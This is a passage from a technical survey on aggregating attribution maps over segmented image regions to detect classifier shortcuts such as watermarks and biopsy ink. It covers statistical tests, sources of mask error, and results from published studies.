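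The choice can reverse the order of two segments. In their test with watermarked photographs, the relative figures were 0.0135 for the watermark and 0.0051 for the mane. Suppose that in another dataset these figures are the same, but the watermark occurs in only 20 of 100 images while the mane occurs in all of them:

| Segment | Images with the segment | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
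| Watermark | 20 | 0.0135 | 0.0027 |
| Mane | 100 | 0.0051 | 0.0051 |

The watermark ranks first under relative aggregation and second under absolute aggregation, where its value is about half the mane's. It would need to occur in at least 38 of the 100 images to rank first under both rules.

The relative figure is better for finding rare shortcuts, because the absolute figure shrinks as a shortcut becomes rarer, however strongly the model responds to it. But a relative figure may be based on very few images. A segment that appears in only one image can rank first if it happens to score highly there. Every relative figure should therefore be reported with the number of images it is based on.

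Absolute aggregation of ranks needs a rank for absent segments. Hinns and Martens give them a rank one greater than the number of segments in the image, so all absent segments tie for last place. The penalty for being absent then depends on how many segments the image has. Suppose the watermark ranks first in the 20 images that contain it. If the other 80 images have eleven segments each, it gets rank 12 in those and its average rank is 9.8. If they have four segments each, it gets rank 5 and its average rank is 4.2, even though the model's response to the watermark is the same.

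Researchers who study text classifiers face the same problem with common and rare words. Van der Linden and colleagues examined a rule that adds up the sizes of a word's attributions across all documents and takes the square root of the sum. It assumes that words that occur more often matter more, so it favours words like "the". Their alternative divides the sum by the number of documents that contain the word, much like relative aggregation. This assumes that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs, which is wrong if the word matters for one class but not for others.

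Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, found a way to avoid favouring either very common or very rare words. Their method marks certain words in each document as "anchors", meaning that the prediction is likely to stay the same as long as the word stays in place, even if other words change. The method makes mistakes, so they assume that a marked word is a genuine anchor with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise a random word. For each word $w$, let $a_w$ be its share of all the marked words and $b_w$ its share of all the unmarked ones. The estimated importance is

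$$q_w = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,a_w - \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\right) b_w$$

For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, "the" makes up 5% of marked words and 6% of unmarked ones, and "Christmas" makes up 3% of marked words and 0.1% of unmarked ones. A simple count ranks "the" first, but the formula gives it 4% and "Christmas" 5.9%. A word that occurs only once also scores low because it makes up a tiny share of the marked words. In experiments, the words chosen this way affected the predictions more than those chosen by sums or averages.

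The formula could be adapted to segments by counting how often each one ranks first in its image and how often it doesn't. Hinns and Martens have not tried this, but they suggest the rules in van der Linden and colleagues' paper as future work.

### Significance tests and critical difference diagrams

Hinns and Martens display their results in critical difference diagrams. Each segment appears on a line at its average rank, and a bar connects segments whose difference is not statistically significant. Connected segments may still differ in importance, but by an amount that the sample is too small to detect.

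Each bar is based on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two segments using a pair of measurements from each image. The test subtracts one segment's attribution value from the other's, ranks the differences across images by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. If neither segment tends to receive more attribution, the two sums should be similar.

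Suppose the differences between eyes and ears in six pictures are 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and −1. The positive ranks sum to 20 and the negative ranks to 1. If each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, all 64 possible patterns of signs would be equally likely, and four of them are at least this lopsided. The p-value is 4/64, or about 0.06, which is just above the usual cutoff of 0.05 even though the eyes scored higher in five of the six pictures.

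A diagram with twelve segments involves 66 such comparisons. With a cutoff of 0.05 for each, about three would be expected to come out significant even if no segments differed. The Holm correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/66, the next with 0.05/65 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its cutoff. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less.

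The diagrams get their name from an older procedure, recommended by Janez Demšar for comparing machine-learning methods, which Nishankar and colleagues used. A Friedman test first checks whether there are any differences at all among the ranks. If there are, two items differ significantly when their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference

$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

where $k$ is the number of items, $N$ is the number of cases in which they were ranked and $q$ is a constant from a table. Nishankar and colleagues ranked eleven attribution methods on eight networks, so their critical difference was 5.34 ranks, about half the scale. They therefore draw conclusions only from large differences. With 100 cases it would have been 1.5. Hinns and Martens test each pair of segments separately instead, so the distance between two segments in their diagrams doesn't determine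 whether the difference is significant.

A paired test needs a value for both segments in every image, so Hinns and Martens base their diagrams on absolute aggregation. They warn that this tends to rank segments higher when they are detected in more images, which can hide rare cases. To compensate, they print each segment's relative average rank and number of images beside its name. Absolute aggregation can also make attribution methods seem to agree more than they do. Hinns and Martens found considerable agreement among six methods on the same Chihuahua photographs, but all six diagrams had the same missing segments.

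For example, suppose the watermark and the mane each receive exactly their average attribution in every image that contains them. Over all 100 images, the Wilcoxon test finds that the mane receives significantly more attribution than the watermark (p of about 0.01), because the mane automatically scores higher in the 80 images without a watermark. In the 20 images that contain both, the watermark receives significantly more (p of about 0.000002). A test of what the model does when a watermark is present should use only those 20 images.

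### Images, seeds and subgroups

Significance tests and confidence intervals should treat the image, not the pixel, as the unit. A hundred images of 224 by 224 pixels contain about five million pixels, but neighbouring pixels are far from independent, and a Grad-CAM map often has only 49 separate values. Counting every pixel as a separate observation would make the results look much more certain than they are. If several photographs show the same patient or come from the same burst, the patient or burst should be the unit.

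The bootstrap is a simple way to compute a confidence interval for any of these statistics. A program draws as many images as the dataset contains, at random and with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then recalculates the whole table, and repeats both steps a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for a segment form its 95% confidence interval. Drawing whole images keeps each image's segments together, and the number of images that contain a rare segment varies from one resample to the next, as it would between new samples.

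This interval applies only to the model tested. Training usually starts from random weights and presents the images in random order, so retraining with a different seed produces a different network, which may rely more or less on a watermark. A claim about what a dataset or training method teaches a classifier therefore requires testing several trained networks and reporting the variation between them separately. Some attribution methods also use random sampling. Nishankar and colleagues ran theirs with a single seed and note that more seeds would give a better estimate of their most extreme averages.

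The choice of images also limits the conclusions. For some of their diagrams, Hinns and Martens used 100 images per class and left out mislabelled or ambiguous ones. This makes the diagrams easier to interpret, but they show the model's behaviour only on clear images, and a shortcut may matter most when the image is unclear.

Results should also be reported separately for each class, because the same segment can count towards one class and against another. Pfau and colleagues found that high attribution on ink was associated with lower accuracy for most diagnoses, but with higher accuracy for melanoma and seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth). If the diagnoses were combined, the two patterns would partly cancel out.

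Separate figures for correct and wrong predictions are useful for a similar reason. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of images wrong, and the watermark's share is 0.5 in those images and 0.05 in the others. The overall average is only 0.07, which would give readers no reason to connect the watermark with the errors. For wrong predictions, the report should also state whether the maps explain the class the model chose or the correct one, since the two maps can highlight different regions.

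### What a mean hides

Suppose the watermark's attribution share is 0.9 in 20% of images and 0.05 in the rest. The mean is

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.22$$

The mean of 0.22 suggests that the model gives the watermark moderate weight in every image, but no image has a share near 0.22. A confidence interval doesn't reveal this. With 100 such images, it would run from about 0.15 to 0.29, which correctly describes the uncertainty in the mean but contains none of the individual values.

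The median is 0.05, which describes most of the images but not the 20% in which the watermark dominates. Comparing the median with the mean at least shows that something is unusual. When Nishankar and colleagues measured how much small changes to an image altered its Grad-CAM++ map, one network had a median of 2.0 and a mean of 18.1. The highest value among the 100 images was 523.

*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) makes the same objection to the averages shown by common software for explaining models. All ten developers in the preliminary interviews used rankings based on such averages, although some knew that an average can miss a rare feature with a large effect. The paper suggests adding other statistics, such as the range between a feature's highest and lowest attribution. In a further study, seven developers saw rankings by four statistics. They became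 less certain that they understood the model as they noticed more of its complexity, but they worried about the time the comparison would take.

In the watermark example, the range would be 0.85, which is a clear warning, but a single odd image could produce the same range. A histogram of the shares would show both groups and their sizes. When there is no room for a histogram, the percentage of images with a share above 0.5, which is 20% here, is a good substitute.

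With a dozen segments, the groups may differ in several shares at once, and clustering can find them. In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) convert each prediction's attributions into shares and measure how differently any two predictions rank the features, giving more weight to the important ones. They group similar predictions and represent each group by its most central member. In one test on artificial data, a network had to use feature A for half the examples and feature B for the other half. The method found a group of 953 examples whose central member had a share of 0.93 for A, and a group of 1,047 whose central member had a share of 0.95 for B. If every example in a group had the same shares as its central member, the averages across the dataset would be 0.47 for A and 0.53 for B, as though the network used both features about equally for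 every example.

Ibrahim and colleagues designed the method for features with clear meanings, so it suits named segments better than single pixels. Applied to segment shares, it would group images by what the attribution falls on. Unlike SpRAy, it could therefore group together images with watermarks in different corners. An image without a watermark would have a watermark share of zero. The analyst still has to choose the number of groups, and a shortcut that affects only a few images may not get its own group unless that number is large.

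## Where the region labels come from and how their errors enter

A region statistic depends on the mask as much as on the attribution map. If a mask labelled "ear" covers part of the cheek, attribution on that part counts as attribution on the ear. Masks can come from people, segmentation programs, or programs that copy labels from a few pictures people have annotated.

### Masks drawn by people

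Moayeri and colleagues built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with masks for the object and for 18 attributes such as ears, wheels and text. They hired online workers to tick the attributes present in each picture and then outline them. To qualify for the outlining, a worker had to reach an average IoU of 0.7 with reference masks on five trial segmentations. To check quality during the work, the researchers mixed in images that had reference masks, and the average IoU on these was 0.745.

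Average recall in the ticking stage was 0.84 on the check images, so the workers overlooked about one attribute in six. The outlining stage let the researchers remove attributes that workers had ticked by mistake, but an attribute that nobody had ticked never got a mask. Seven of the attributes, including "metallic", "tall" and "rectangular", reuse the mask of the whole object. A truck with all three gets the same region statistic for each, so the figures can't show which of them matters.

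*PartImageNet* (2021) provides part masks for 158 ImageNet classes. It defines parts for broad groups such as quadrupeds, so a dog's head has a label but its ears and muzzle have no separate ones. It excludes pictures in which the parts were hidden and pictures with more than one suitable object. This makes the masks cleaner, but statistics based on them describe only clear pictures of single objects.

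*PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended part masks to all 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet benchmark, with 100 pictures per class. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours on 91,000 newly annotated pictures, or about five minutes per picture. Inspectors checked ten pictures from each class and sent the whole class back if two or more failed. A class with flawed masks in a tenth of its pictures would still pass about 74% of the time. The pictures all come from ImageNet's training set, so most ImageNet classifiers were trained on them, and their attribution maps may differ on pictures outside that set.

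### Masks from segmentation programs

Pfau and colleagues needed masks only for the ink on skin photographs. For each of 300 photographs, they ran three sets of rules that select pixels by hue and intensity, and kept the mask that looked most accurate. They blurred the edges of these masks to allow for uncertainty, then trained a segmentation network on them. From a manual review, they judged that the network performed at human level on 95% of images, but they had no hand-drawn masks to measure its pixel-level accuracy against.

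This gap matters because dark pigment in a lesion can look like ink. Pfau and colleagues suggest that this similarity is one reason their classifier treated ink differently in melanoma and seborrheic keratosis. If the segmenter also mistakes pigment for ink, some of the attribution they counted as falling on ink actually fell on the lesion. The researchers used the segmenter to decide which photographs counted as inked when they assembled their training sets, so its errors could affect the classifiers as well as the measurements.

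Kobs and Hotho used U²-Net, a network that separates the most prominent object from the rest of a picture. They compared its masks with hand-drawn ones on a random sample from each of their three datasets, and U²-Net's masks covered more than 90% of the object on average. Such a detector needs no list of object names, but it can only distinguish foreground from background.

Other programs accept a written prompt. Grounded SAM uses one model to find the objects that match the words and another to outline them. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, prompted it with the class name followed by "foreground objects". On 12,419 ImageNet pictures with existing masks, its masks had an average IoU of 0.93 with the existing ones. They added "foreground objects" so that the mask would include other prominent items, such as a bucket beside an animal. Their analysis therefore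 counts attribution on the bucket as foreground, but it would count as background if the mask covered only the animal.

For their Segment Attribution Tables, Hinns and Martens prompted a similar program, DINO-X, with twelve parts for each class. They asked ChatGPT to propose parts likely to be typical of the class, then removed any that were too abstract or hard to detect. They don't report an accuracy figure for the resulting masks.

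Tests of other programs suggest that parts are much harder to segment than whole objects. *PCA-Seg* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that segments parts from their names. On the Pascal-Part-116 benchmark, its mean IoU was 0.572 for kinds of parts it had seen in training and 0.435 for kinds it had not. On the more varied ADE20K-Part-234, the figures were 0.408 and 0.192. These were the best results in the comparison. Giving the model the correct outline and name of each object raised the figure for unseen parts on ADE20K-Part-234 to 0.482, so much of the difficulty lay in finding the object that the part belonged to. An earlier model in the same comparison labelled a dog's torso as its neck and missed its nose. DINO-X is a different program, so these figures don't measure its accuracy, but they are a good reason to check its part masks before relying on them.

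Li and colleagues found similar problems in a visual comparison. VLPart, another program that accepts part names, gave roughly reasonable labels only for the kinds of parts in its training data. SAM, the outlining model in Grounded SAM, follows visible edges well but doesn't name what it outlines, and it did poorly on a camel whose parts had no clear boundaries. A conventional segmenter trained on the new masks did better. Its accuracy improved further when the researchers used each picture's known class to rule out impossible parts, such as a radio button on a cat. Someone auditing a classifier on labelled pictures can do the same, provided they use the true class and not the classifier's prediction.

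### Labels copied from annotated pictures

Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, reduce the labelling work by copying labels from a small annotated collection. Their system, GEPC, explains classifiers in terms of named parts. For their bird and car datasets, they annotated 15% of the images in each class.

To label a new picture, the program first divides it into superpixels, which are small patches of similar colour. It then finds an annotated picture that looks similar, with the object in much the same pose. For the centre of each superpixel, it searches the annotated picture for the best matching point and copies the label found there. The match depends partly on appearance. If $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are lists of a neural network's feature values at the two points, the appearance score is

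$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}\right)^d$$

where a larger $d$ gives a greater advantage to close matches. The program also favours matches that agree on how far the object has shifted between the two pictures. This helps to prevent it from matching a wing tip with a tail of the same colour.

The method labeled an average of 84.28% of superpixels correctly across 158 classes when tested against PartImageNet's masks. Rathore and Tadepalli list six classes separately, with accuracies from 84.10% for walker hounds to 95.04% for sports cars. These six average about 90%, so they are easier than the typical class. A superpixel can also straddle two regions, such as a beak and the sky, and because it gets only one label, part of it is mislabeled even if the match is perfect.

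### Why the accuracy figures cannot be ranked

The figures in the table measure different things.

| Masks | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| RIVAL10 workers (Moayeri and colleagues) | IoU with reference masks | 0.745 |
| Ink segmenter (Pfau and colleagues) | Images judged "human level" by eye | 95% |
| U²-Net (Kobs and Hotho) | Part of the object that the mask covers | over 90% |
| Grounded SAM (Agarwal and colleagues) | IoU for whole foregrounds | 0.93 |
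| DINO-X parts (Hinns and Martens) | None reported | – |
| Label transfer (Rathore and Tadepalli) | Superpixels with the right label | 84.28% |

A single mask can score very differently on these measures. Suppose an object fills 100 pixels of a 1,000-pixel picture, and 85 pixels of a 100-pixel mask fall on it. The IoU is 85/115, or 0.74, but the mask covers 85% of the object and labels 97% of the picture's pixels correctly. Coverage ignores background inside the mask, so a mask of the whole picture would score 100%.

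Even two IoU figures may not be comparable, because the same boundary error lowers IoU more for small regions. If a mask is one pixel too small on every side, its IoU is 0.96 for a square 100 pixels wide but only 0.64 for one 10 pixels wide. Grounded SAM's IoU of 0.93 for whole foregrounds therefore doesn't show that it outlines regions more accurately than the RIVAL10 workers, who also had to outline ears and beaks.

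### Extra pixels and missing pixels

The harm from a mask error depends on the region statistic. Suppose an object covers 40% of a picture and receives 70% of the attribution, spread evenly within the object and within the background. The table compares an exact mask with one that includes too much and one that includes too little. It gives the mean relative to the average for the whole picture.

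| Mask | Mean attribution | Attribution share | Size-corrected score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact | 1.75 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Adds background equal to 20% of the picture | 1.33 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Misses a tenth of the object | 1.75 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The extra background doesn't change the size-corrected score because the score depends only on the attribution outside the mask:

$$s = 1 - \frac{\text{mean attribution outside the mask}}{\text{mean attribution in the whole picture}}$$

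Kobs and Hotho chose to measure how much of the object the mask covers because they considered it more important to include the object than to exclude the background. That is also the right priority for their score, because missing part of the object raises the mean attribution outside the mask, while including background with average attribution leaves that mean unchanged.

### Missed segments

A segmenter may also miss a segment entirely, especially a faint or small one. Suppose 100 pictures have a watermark, with a mean attribution of 3 in the 60 where it is clear and 1 in the 40 where it is faint. The true average is 2.2. If the segmenter finds only the clear watermarks, relative aggregation overestimates the average at 3.0 because it leaves out the other 40 pictures, while absolute aggregation underestimates it at 1.8 because it counts them as zeros.

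The attribution on a missed watermark counts towards the background, or towards a larger segment that contains the watermark. False detections cause the opposite problem. For example, a program prompted with "watermark" might mark a shop sign, and the sign's attribution would then enter the watermark's average.

### Coarse maps and small segments

Even a perfect segmentation mask is of little use if the attribution map is too coarse to separate the labeled regions. Each cell of a typical Grad-CAM map covers 32 by 32 pixels of the image, an area larger than many ears or eyes.

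Suppose a dog's eye measures 12 by 8 pixels, the classifier relies only on that eye, and Grad-CAM correctly puts all the attribution in the cell that contains it. The eye fills 96 of the cell's 1,024 pixels, so its attribution share is 0.09, and the other 0.91 falls on the surrounding face. Its size-corrected score is also 0.09, when it should be 1. Programs usually smooth the map when they enlarge it, which spreads the attribution further. If the nose lies in the same cell, the nose and eye will have similar mean attributions whichever one the classifier uses.

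Finer grids help. Agarwal and colleagues use a 14-by-14 map, where each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. If all the attribution fell in one cell, the eye's share could reach 0.375.

The analyst can test whether a map is fine enough for a segment by shrinking the segment's mask to the map's grid, enlarging it again in the same way as the map, and computing the region statistic as if the result were an attribution map. The value is roughly what a map centred on the segment would produce. If it is as low as the value for the eye, the analyst should merge the segment with its neighbours or use a finer attribution method.

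### Bright edges and mask padding

Methods that score individual pixels often give the highest scores along the edges of objects, where brightness or colour changes sharply and many of a network's filters respond. An error of one or two pixels in the mask can therefore include or exclude the highest-scoring part of the map. Hinns and Martens found that their masks were often slightly too small, so they extended each by two pixels.

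This adjustment affects small segments much more than large ones. Adding two pixels on every side doubles the area of the 12-by-8 eye, from 96 to 192 pixels, but enlarges a 100-by-80 body by only 9%. Suppose pixels inside either mask score 1, those just outside score 4 because they lie on the edge, and those further out score 0.5.

| Padding | Eye, mean attribution | Body, mean attribution |
|---|---:|---:|
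| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 pixel | 1.94 | 1.13 |
| 2 pixels | 1.55 | 1.10 |

Without padding, the segments tie. With two pixels of padding, the eye scores clearly higher, although the map is the same and both segments have equally bright edges. Padding is still reasonable when the masks are so small that they would otherwise leave out the edges altogether. But if small segments rank high in a table computed with padding, the padding may be part of the reason. Padding can also make neighbouring segments overlap, and then their attribution shares no longer add up to 1.

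### Cues without a name

Every list of names leaves something out. If "watermark" isn't on the list for the 100-pixel horse picture from the earlier sections, the watermark's four pixels are counted as background. The background then has 54 pixels with a total score of 54, so its mean is 1.0 and its size-corrected score is 0, the same as the body's. Judging by the table, the classifier would seem to have no preference for any part of the picture.

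Hinns and Martens avoided this in their zebra test because they had added the watermarks themselves. They used the same parts as for ordinary zebras but replaced "neck", which had mattered least, with "watermark". The test shows that the method can rank a shortcut whose name is on the list, but not that someone who had never thought of watermarks would have found the shortcut.

Parts of the object can be missing from the labels in the same way. For PartImageNet++, Li and colleagues took part names from the Wikidata knowledge base or asked volunteers which parts they considered important for recognising the object. They aimed for three to eight parts per class. When two parts largely coincided, the annotators marked only the larger one, so the labels for an acoustic guitar include the fingerboard but not the strings. If a classifier recognised guitars by their strings, the attribution would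 count towards the fingerboard.

A longer list of categories reduces this problem but may make the masks worse. In Yin and colleagues' tests on whole scenes from the ADE20K dataset, mean IoU fell from 0.381 with 150 categories to 0.161 with 847. The longer list also contains rarer categories, which probably accounts for part of the drop.

### Checking the masks

An analyst can recompute the results with zero, one, two and four pixels of padding. A ranking that changes with the padding isn't reliable enough to report as a finding about the classifier.

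Hand-drawn masks for a random sample of pictures, including some in which the segmenter found nothing, are also useful. Moayeri and colleagues estimated 30 to 45 seconds per mask, so a hundred pictures with twelve segments each would take 10 to 15 hours. The analyst should compare the region statistics from the two sets of masks as well as computing their IoU, because a mask with a mediocre IoU may still give nearly the right attribution share. Errors on rare segments are hard to estimate from a small sample. If the sample contains 30 watermarks and the segmenter finds them all, it could still be missing almost one in ten in the full dataset.

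Finally, the report should give the attribution share and size-corrected score of the area that no mask covers. A large share or a high score suggests that a name is missing. A score near zero doesn't rule this out, as the horse picture shows, so the analyst should also find the brightest unlabelled patch in each picture and look through a few dozen of them. In the horse picture, that patch would be the watermark.

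## What studies have found with region statistics

Region statistics are easy to compute for any trained classifier, but hard to check when nobody knows which parts of the image the classifier uses. Some researchers have compared their results with common sense or medical knowledge. Others have built training sets with a shortcut of known strength, which is a better test.

### Results for ordinary models

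Hinns and Martens examined VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, on 100 photographs each of Chihuahuas, fire engines and zebras. For Chihuahuas, the highest-ranked segments were all parts of the face, with the eyes first. They find this logical because dogs in ImageNet mostly face the camera. They may well be right, but the eyes are also small, and padding the masks by two pixels favours small segments with bright edges. Covering the eyes and checking whether the classifier still recognised the dog would be a more direct test.

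Common sense is less useful for judging a model that estimates where a photograph was taken. Theiner and colleagues studied a network that does this by choosing among about 15,600 cells of the world map. They computed concept influence, the size-adjusted peak share described earlier, for 25,600 Flickr photographs. A score of 1 means a region has as many of the highest-scoring pixels as expected for its area. The table gives some of the median scores for photographs the network placed within 25 km of the true location.

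| Region | Photographs | Median concept influence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tower | 58 | 1.51 |
| Sky | 2,114 | 1.29 |
| Building | 1,851 | 1.13 |
| Mountain | 439 | 1.09 |
| Car | 149 | 0.21 |
| Water | 432 | 0.16 |
| Grass | 380 | 0.11 |
| Road | 463 | 0.07 |

Towers and mountains are good clues to a location, while grass looks much the same everywhere. The sky's high score surprised Theiner and colleagues. They suspected that the network was responding to skylines, and that some of the attribution on the outline of a mountain or tower was falling just inside the sky mask. When they widened every mask by three pixels, the median rose by 0.44 for mountains and 0.34 for towers, but only by 0.16 for the sky. They take this as confirmation, and it is reasonable evidence for mountains and towers, but the score for buildings rose by only 0.17, about as much as the sky's. They think this is because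 "building" covers many kinds of structure, and that skyscrapers alone would show the effect. Shrinking the sky mask would test the idea more directly, since the sky's score should then fall.

The scores also changed with the accuracy of the location estimate. For people, the median was 0.79 in photographs that the network placed within 25 km of their true location and 1.15 in those it placed 750 to 2,500 km away. For window panes, it rose from 1.04 to 2.13. Theiner and colleagues conclude that such objects matter more when the network can make only a rough estimate. However, the two groups contain different photographs, and the difference in scores may come from that rather than from how the network uses people or windows. An indoor portrait, for example, contains little else that could receive attribution.

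### Brain regions and the effect of size

In medical imaging, researchers can compare attribution maps with what doctors know about a disease. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Böhle, Eitel and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people using three-dimensional brain scans. The researchers believed they were the first to use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to diagnose a disease from such scans. They used data from 193 patients and 151 healthy controls, many of whom had several scans. The network classified 88% of the 172 test scans correctly.

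The researchers aligned all the scans with a standard brain so they could use an anatomical atlas as the set of masks. They added up the relevance for Alzheimer's in each region. The totals mainly followed region size, as expected from the earlier discussion of attribution share.

Böhle and colleagues therefore also used two statistics that correct for size. One was mean relevance. The other, which they call gain, compares patients with controls:

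$$\text{gain}_S = \frac{\text{average total relevance in region } S \text{ among patients}}{\text{average total relevance in region } S \text{ among controls}}$$

Size cancels out because the region has the same number of voxels (3D pixels) in every aligned scan. Gain also removes any bias toward a region that the network or the attribution method has regardless of the disease. The regions with the highest gain were mostly in the temporal lobe and included the hippocampus (which is involved in memory) and the amygdala, both of which shrink in Alzheimer's disease.

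A gain above 1 may only reflect the network's higher scores for patients, though. The maps explain the network's score for Alzheimer's, and LRP is designed to make the relevance add up to that score. Suppose the average score is 0.9 for patients and 0.15 for controls. The total relevance is then six times as high in patients, so a region that received the same share of the total in both groups would have a gain of 6. A region stands out only if its gain exceeds the gain for the whole brain.

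This also weakens one of the study's arguments for LRP. Böhle and colleagues found that LRP separated patients from controls much more clearly than guided backpropagation, a gradient method. But LRP maps, unlike gradient maps, have to add up to the network's score. That score differs between the groups, so the LRP totals would differ whether or not the maps picked out the right regions.

The researchers also checked how far the results depended on an LRP setting, $\beta$, that controls how much weight the method gives to evidence against the diagnosis. They compared the ten highest-ranked regions at five values of $\beta$. The ranking by total relevance changed least, the ranking by mean relevance changed more, and the ranking by gain changed most. At high values of $\beta$, controls have very little relevance in some regions, and dividing by a number near zero makes the gain erratic. The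 totals mostly reflect region size, which $\beta$ doesn't affect, so their ranking would be fairly stable anyway.

The size of the hippocampus provided more persuasive evidence. Among correctly classified patients, those with a smaller hippocampus tended to have more relevance there in the LRP maps, with a correlation of −0.56. For guided backpropagation, the correlation was 0.10 and not significant. This suggests the LRP maps reflected something about the individual patient. But people with a small hippocampus often have more advanced disease, which could raise the Alzheimer's score and with it the relevance in every region. Comparing the hippocampus's share of the relevance with its volume would help rule this out.

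A 2024 review, *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, notes that three studies of Alzheimer's classifiers consistently identified the hippocampus and other parts of the temporal lobe as important. These studies are not fully independent support, because the review's table lists two of them with the same database and the same number of people, 344. Agreement with medical knowledge also can't show that a surprising region is a mistake, or that an expected one is the reason for the decision. In a more demanding test, *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia* (2024) used LRP maps from a dementia classifier to help forecast which patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop dementia, and reports that the maps complemented the classifier's own prediction. This indicates that the maps contain useful medical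 information, although a map can be useful without accurately showing how the classifier reached its score.

### Changing how strongly a cue predicts the label

If researchers control the training data, they can check whether a region statistic rises when a shortcut becomes more useful. Pfau and colleagues did this with the ink that doctors use to mark skin lesions for biopsy. Their 12,563 photographs covered six named diagnoses and an "Other" group. Ink appeared in 76% of the photographs of actinic keratosis (a precancerous growth), 58% of those of melanomas, and 48% of those of ordinary moles. A classifier could therefore use the ink to improve its predictions slightly.

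For comparison, the researchers built a training set in which ink did not predict the diagnosis. They kept all the photographs with ink and added half as many without ink for each diagnosis, so about two thirds of the photographs for every diagnosis contained ink. The models trained on the two sets performed about equally well, so performance alone would have given little reason to prefer one to the other. On the full validation set, the average area under the ROC curve was 0.757 for the model trained on the original data and 0.746 for the one trained on the balanced data. This area is the probability that a model ranks a random photograph with a given diagnosis above a random photograph without it.

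After balancing, the variance in mean attribution on ink between diagnoses fell from 0.007 to 0.003, as expected if the model no longer used ink to predict the diagnosis. The fall was not statistically significant (P = 0.33), so it doesn't establish a real improvement, but the test could have missed one. It seems to have used just one average per diagnosis, or seven values for each model, so only a very large difference would have been significant.

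The original model put the most attribution on ink in photographs of melanoma, and Pfau and colleagues suggest that it treated ink as evidence for melanoma. This is puzzling because ink was slightly less common with melanoma than average in the training data, so it should have counted against that diagnosis. They considered whether doctors might mark melanomas in a distinctive way. To test this, they trained a model on pictures in which everything except the ink had been replaced with a uniform colour. It was right 28% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common diagnosis, so the appearance of the ink alone revealed little. They therefore prefer the explanation mentioned earlier, that ink resembles dark pigment, but say that it needs further experiments.

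Hinns and Martens compared two models trained on the Biased Action Recognition dataset to recognise actions in photographs. In the dataset's training pictures, each of six actions usually takes place in one kind of setting, such as climbing on rock walls or diving under water. The test pictures show the same actions in other settings. One model learned from the training pictures alone. The other had the same design but also trained on some of the test pictures, with images randomly cropped and flipped to add variety.

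The study compared two models on climbing, diving and fishing. The person had a higher mean attribution in the second model for all three actions, while rock, water and sea generally had a lower one. However, the person ranked first in only one of the six combinations of model and action. The change is in the desired direction, but the second model differed in both its training pictures and its augmentation, so we can't tell which caused the change. Each model also seems to come from a single training run, and the mean attributions aren't corrected for differences in scale between models.

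### An early warning that does not measure reliance

The watermark experiment by Hinns and Martens is more informative because it varies a single cue in steps. They trained several networks on their photographs of horses and zebras, watermarking a different proportion of the zebra photographs for each network. The watermarks varied in wording but not in colour or size. They then tested each network on clean and watermarked versions of the test photographs, and recorded the difference in accuracy between the versions and the watermark's average rank among twelve segments.

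The watermark ranked clearly among the most influential segments once it was on about 15% of the zebra pictures in training. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until the proportion passed 25%, so the region statistic made the problem visible when an ordinary accuracy test showed little sign of it. This is useful because rare shortcuts are the hardest to find by other means.

Above 25%, the watermark's average rank improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the accuracy gap grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points. At a gap of 50 points, the network relied entirely on the watermark. It called every marked picture a zebra and every unmarked one a horse, so it scored 100% on the marked version of the test and 50% on the clean one. The ranks alone show that both networks responded to the watermark, but not that only the network with the 3.6-point gap could still recognise a zebra without it.

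This is partly because ranks have a ceiling. A segment with an average rank of 2.3 can improve by at most 1.3 places, however dominant it becomes. Attribution shares would have more room to grow, but they also measure where the attribution falls, not what would happen without the watermark.

The accuracy gap is also an imperfect measure of reliance. Suppose a network classifies 96% of the clean pictures correctly. Adding watermarks to the zebras can then raise its accuracy by at most 4 points, even if the watermark greatly increases the zebra score in every picture. The gap becomes large only when the network has not learned other ways to recognise zebras. The early signal at 15% may therefore reflect real reliance that accuracy could not reveal. Adding the watermark to pictures of horses, or measuring the change in the zebra score instead of accuracy, would test this.

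The signal could also be partly an artefact, because a watermark has sharp, high-contrast edges, which often attract attribution. Checking this requires the watermark's rank in a network trained without any watermarks, which the paper's discussion of the series doesn't give. If that rank were ninth, a rank of 2.3 would be strong evidence that training had taught the network to use the watermark, but if it were already third, most of the signal would be unrelated to the shortcut. Anyone repeating the experiment should report this baseline first.

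### Do the statistics predict mistakes?

A region statistic would be more useful if it identified the pictures that a classifier is likely to get wrong. Pfau and colleagues sorted their validation photographs by the attribution on ink. They calculated the accuracy on the photographs with the least, then kept raising the limit until the subset included all of them. To summarise the trend, they used Kendall's $\tau$, which compares every pair of limits:

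$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in which accuracy rises} - \text{pairs in which it falls}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

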